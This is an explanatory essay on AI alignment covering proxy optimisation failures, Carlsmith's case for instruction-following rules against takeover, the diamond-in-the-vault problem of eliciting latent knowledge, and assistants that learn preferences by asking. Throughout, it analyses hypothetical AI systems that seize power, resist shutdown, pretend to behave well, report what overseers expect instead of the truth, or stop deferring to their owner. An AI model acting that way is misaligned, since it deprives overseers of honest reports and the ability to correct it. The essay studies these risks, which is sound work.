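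Light tails are enough to make optimisation safe only if the error is also independent of the true value. For example, a restaurant guide's reviewers might judge excellent and terrible restaurants perfectly but make errors on ordinary ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so their tails are light. An error above 6 still occurs about once in 740 ordinary restaurants, while a true value above 6 occurs about once in a billion. Nearly every restaurant that scores above 6 is therefore ordinary, and the proportion is even greater at higher scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains the result of an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training language models too hard to maximise a small reward model's score made them worse by the true standard.

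### Values that a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who values several features of the world and a system whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature can mean less of another. They identify the exact conditions under which a system that optimises such a goal indefinitely will make things arbitrarily bad for the person.

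Suppose a system divides a town's budget of 12 million between roads, schools and the water supply. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra million spent on a service helps less than the last, and giving any service close to nothing is disastrous. The proxy leaves out water.

| Roads | Schools | Water | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
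| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

The system helps at first, because the town was spending too much on water. The harm comes later, when the last cut to the water budget raises the proxy by 0.03 and lowers the true value by 2.27. A short trial would make the system look successful.

In this example, only the shared budget connects the three services. A real town couldn't keep its schools open without water, so a system whose goals included good schools would have some reason to keep the pipes working. The result is most worrying for things that people value but that contribute little to the system's goals.

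Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that developers could let the goal refer to everything people value, or that people could update the goal as they see its effects. In the town, residents could include water in the proxy in time if they noticed the water pressure falling and the system let them make the change.

Rewarding the wrong thing in a proxy can be as bad as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can go badly wrong if it gives even a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose a system earns 100 points whenever it delivers a new medicine and then needs 1,000 days to develop the next one. The proxy also awards 5 points for each day on which a medicine is ready to deliver. Holding on to the first medicine forever earns 5 points a day, while delivering medicines earns about 0.1 a day, so the system that scores best on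 the proxy never helps a patient.

### Whether a system's concepts have to be exactly right

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Jan Kulveit extends this worry from goals to the concepts in them, including a language model's concept of goodness. An image classifier may label every ordinary photograph of an apple as people would. But if someone keeps adjusting a picture's pixels to maximize how apple-like the classifier rates it, the picture moves away from what people would call an apple, even though nobody set out to fool the classifier.

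He therefore worries about training language models harder on rewards, or handing important decisions over to them because they behave well now. If their concept of goodness is natural in the strong sense, he worries instead that people will retrain a good system to serve their own narrower aims. He doesn't claim to know which case is true.

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts much of this. He grants for the sake of argument that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimised hard enough for them. He also thinks systems built with current methods may well have strange motivations. But he doesn't think disaster follows, because he doesn't want developers to build a system they would trust to run the future.

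Yudkowsky calls such a system a sovereign AI. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take control from people, although it would then use that control for good. He prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

Carlsmith thinks this calls for motivations about actions rather than outcomes. A person who cares about honesty in this way won't tell a lie today, even if refusing means she will tell five next week. Someone who only wanted fewer lies would tell it. Similarly, Carlsmith wants a system to reject a rogue option because of what it is, without adding up its future effects.

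Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many strange drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more power. Carlsmith replies that wanting power a little isn't enough to make a system try to take it. The attempt might fail, the system might have strong motivations against it, and people might have left it few ways to try. Their argument works best if the system had almost nothing to lose by taking over. Carlsmith doubts that this will be true of the first systems capable enough to be very useful.

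### Which inputs matter

Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs, on which a system has no real chance of getting away with rogue behaviour, from dangerous ones, on which it does. He then divides the task of making a system safe into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't just pretending to be well behaved.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new cases, until developers have good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
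4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those inputs.

Strange motivations mostly threaten the second and third steps, so he assumes developers have managed the other two. A system whose good behaviour comes from a mix of alien drives will do something odd on some input. For this to be a catastrophe, the system would have to actually receive a dangerous input and respond by seeking power against its instructions. If it produced nonsense instead, it would be useless in that case but not a threat to everyone. His main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they show only that the system will behave imperfectly somewhere.

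He compares choosing the options that fit an instruction with recognising cats. Image classifiers probably don't recognise cats as we do, but they can still be reliable on new photographs. Choosing options may be a similar task, and developers can study it the same way, by training a system on one set of cases and testing it on another.

In Carlsmith's example, one system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first system safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, as long as the two concepts also agree in the cases that matter for safety. People already rely on this kind of overlap. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act would be honest, but someone who trusts Sally with the accounts has little reason to expect Bob to steal. The disagreement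 makes Bob's behaviour a little harder to predict, and Carlsmith accepts that alien concepts would make an AI's behaviour much harder to predict.

He answers the worry about optimisation by distinguishing between sorting pictures of cats and creating the most catlike picture possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat can be good enough for sorting, but maximising it might produce a monster. He thinks rejecting rogue options is more like sorting. Even if a system tried to be as schmonest as possible, its strangest choices wouldn't have to involve seizing power, whereas power is useful for nearly any long-term goal. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to terrible futures, but no similar argument that slightly wrong rules against rogue behaviour lead to a takeover.

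Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could withhold dangerous options from a system while making it more capable, then test it at its new level before giving it any. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so the dangerous inputs might look just like its training inputs.

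### Searching for a way around a rule

The comparison with sorting seems weakest when a system is both sorting its plans and searching for the most effective one. Suppose a system that manages a company rejects any plan it recognises as dishonest, but fails to recognise 1 dishonest plan in 10,000. The chance that it misses at least one is about 0.1% if it considers ten dishonest plans, and over 99.99% if it considers 100,000. Where dishonesty is more profitable, the system will then choose a plan it failed to recognise as dishonest, even though it was searching only for profit and never tried to maximise anything about honesty.

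Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour, and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. Using several rules would help, since far fewer plans would get past all of them. But rules learned from the same examples might all fail on the same plans. Limiting a system's options also helps, because it leaves fewer harmful plans to find.

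The other big obstacle is deciding how much weight to give a rule. If a rule against lying has too little weight, the system will lie when it has enough to gain. If the rule has infinite weight, the system may care about nothing except reducing the chance that something it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore expects useful rules to have a large but finite weight, which someone would have to get about right. Like a goal, a rule could also stop guiding the system if the system changed its ontology.

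One reader of the essay objected that how a classifier handles new pictures is a poor guide to a system that reasons about how to reach a goal. A system that wanted only reward would behave well while developers could control it and badly once they couldn't, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later. The reader expects training to constrain such a system's behaviour without changing its goals. This is mostly a worry that the system would pretend, which Carlsmith treats as a separate step and leaves unsolved. In 2025 he wrote that he had seen little direct evidence of models scheming because they preferred a world that would be worthless to us.

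He is right that alien concepts don't make disaster certain, and Kulveit's apple example doesn't show otherwise. But the more a system searches, the more cases its concepts have to handle correctly, and he doesn't show how many that is for a very capable planner. He himself calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful systems with strange motivations, and he hopes that earlier systems will help people find an alternative.

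### The diamond in the vault

A difference between a system's reading and ours would matter much less if people could detect and correct it. One way to correct a vision model is to retrain it on human similarity judgements, but this works only where people can make those judgements. Correction is harder when the system has learned something that people don't know.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described this problem in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It operates the locks and other machinery, choosing its actions by predicting what will happen. People check on the diamond through a camera. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The footage looks normal, but the AI may have followed the theft well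 enough that its internal numbers contain the information that the diamond is gone.

People would like to ask the AI, "Is the diamond still there?" To get an answer, developers could train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the AI's internal numbers and answers questions. They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), following ARC, calls them the direct translator, which reports what the AI's model of the world contains, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to people.

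| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hides the theft with a picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training examples are all like the first two rows, a million more won't change the odds between the reporters, just as repeating 2, 4, 8 didn't change the odds between Ann and Ben. Examples like the third row would distinguish the two reporters, but people who saw only the footage would label those examples "yes", so training would penalize the reporter that answered correctly.

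Better evidence helps up to a point. With a second camera, or an expert to check the footage for tampering, people could label some of the hidden thefts correctly. But a human simulator could learn to predict what these better-informed people would conclude. The two reporters would still differ wherever the AI knew more than the best-informed person.

Whether training produces the direct translator or the human simulator would depend on its inductive bias. The direct translator has to translate the AI's concepts into ours. If the AI has a concept very like our concept of a diamond, the translation may be short and easy to learn, so it would help if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. If the AI models the world only in terms of atoms, the translation may be very long. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason from evidence, and an AI trained on human text probably already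 has a good one.

### What an impossibility theorem leaves possible

The problem was still open in 2026, when *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues) defined it precisely. It uses diagrams in which arrows show what affects what, what an agent can observe and what its reward depends on. In these diagrams, the reward can't depend directly on anything people can't observe.

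People and an AI can have the same observations and still know different things. In one example, a drone sends its operator everything it senses, including laser distance measurements. The operator sees only a meaningless cloud of points, while the drone's AI can use the same points to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and the developers see the same reports. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers have to infer it. Suppose that in training they always infer it correctly. The argument then goes roughly like this:

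1. An AI that gives its honest best estimate can earn full marks in training.
2. So can an AI that predicts what the developers will mark as correct, because the developers are always right.
3. A training method that looks only at the AI's answers has no grounds for choosing between them.
4. It therefore can't guarantee an honest AI.

The difference might appear only later, when the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed but the developers don't. An honest AI would allow for the fault when it estimated the sunshine, while the other would say whatever the developers were likely to conclude from the faulty report.

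Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. A method could still produce honest agents nearly every time if its inductive bias happened to favour them, and the theorem does not establish how often it would. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can give an AI an incentive to be honest under certain circumstances.

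The theorem applies to methods that judge an AI by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings. Some researchers try to predict a language model's beliefs from its internal numbers, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work that found directions in those numbers related to whether a statement is true, without using labelled statements. But researchers would still have to check that such a direction tracks what the model believes and not what people would believe, which is hard in cases where people are mistaken. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose designing a system to be honest from the start. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it, but Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover such systems.

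*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers tell the model how good the oversight is in each training example, and vary that quality from poor to strong. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Like an inoculation prompt, describing the oversight changes what the examples imply, because the model no longer has to treat a careless judge's verdict as the standard for every answer.

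The method might work well if models learn that, in general, better evaluators are closer to the truth. For example, a model that had seen a novice and an expert judge the same footage might learn that experts notice more thefts. But no example can come from an ideal evaluator. The model could take "ideal" to mean someone who knows everything the model knows, or a very careful person who sees only the footage. Both meanings fit all the examples, so developers would be relying on the model to choose the intended one.

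Friedl and colleagues also set aside the possibility that the AI and its developers have different concepts. In their model, each question is about the value of one named variable, so the AI can't misunderstand what "sunshine" means. Someone who solved their version of the problem would have an AI that answered honestly, but might still have to work out what its answers meant.

### A system that asks

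Instead of giving a system a fixed goal, developers could make it uncertain about what people want and let it ask. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued for systems like this. Suppose a household assistant is considering whether to throw out a box of old letters. It thinks that this would be worth 10 points to the owner if she wants the space and cost her 20 if she treasures them. Asking costs 1 point for the interruption, and the owner always answers correctly. If p is the probability that she wants the space, the assistant expects

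30p − 20 from throwing them out without asking, and 10p − 1 from asking first.

| How sure the assistant is that she wants the space | Throw them out | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |

At 60% or 90%, the assistant asks because that serves its own goal, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying people. This is an advantage over a system that is certain of a slightly wrong goal. Asking can also be much faster than watching. In Wentworth's example of an alien ontology, 1,024 possible ideas of a person fitted the training examples. Ten yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half of the remaining ideas, would be enough to find the right one.

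But the assistant stops asking once it is more than 95% sure. If it is sure because it has misread the evidence, it will throw out letters the owner loves and have no reason to let her stop it. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system also might not wait for an answer if it could remove its uncertainty another way, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that scans someone's brain to learn what they want. For these reasons, he doesn't think uncertainty alone will keep a system willing to accept correction.

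Removing the downside of interruptions would fix the example in the table, since asking would then be at least as good as acting at every level of confidence. This works only because the owner in the example never makes a mistake. If she gave the wrong answer 1 time in 20, an assistant that was 99% sure would again expect to do better by ignoring her.

Asking can also fail when the question means different things to the AI and the person it asks. Suppose an AI that cares for an elderly man asks his daughter whether she would like him to be calm. She imagines him reading contentedly by the window and says yes, but the AI's concept of calm includes heavy sedation. She would be equally likely to say yes whichever kind of calm she had in mind, so her answer can't correct the mistake. Asking whether she wants him calm in the evenings too wouldn't correct it either. The AI might become more confident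 with every answer and stop asking.

The AI could do better by asking about a specific case, such as "Would you still want this if he slept for twenty hours a day?", but it has to realise that the case might matter to her. Today's language models would almost certainly realise this about sedation, because people have written so much about it. The danger is greater when a plan's most important effects depend on something people have no word for. The AI could describe those effects accurately in its own terms and get a meaningless answer, or translate them into familiar words and leave out the part people would have objected to.

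Showing people the results instead of describing them runs into Wentworth's pointers problem, since people can approve of a picture that hides what they care about. So a system that learns by asking must also be able to tell people what it knows in terms they understand, which is the problem of the diamond again. People might have to learn a really new concept before they could answer questions about it, as the grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters could check their understanding by solving new puzzles, but someone who learned a concept to approve a plan might have no such test.
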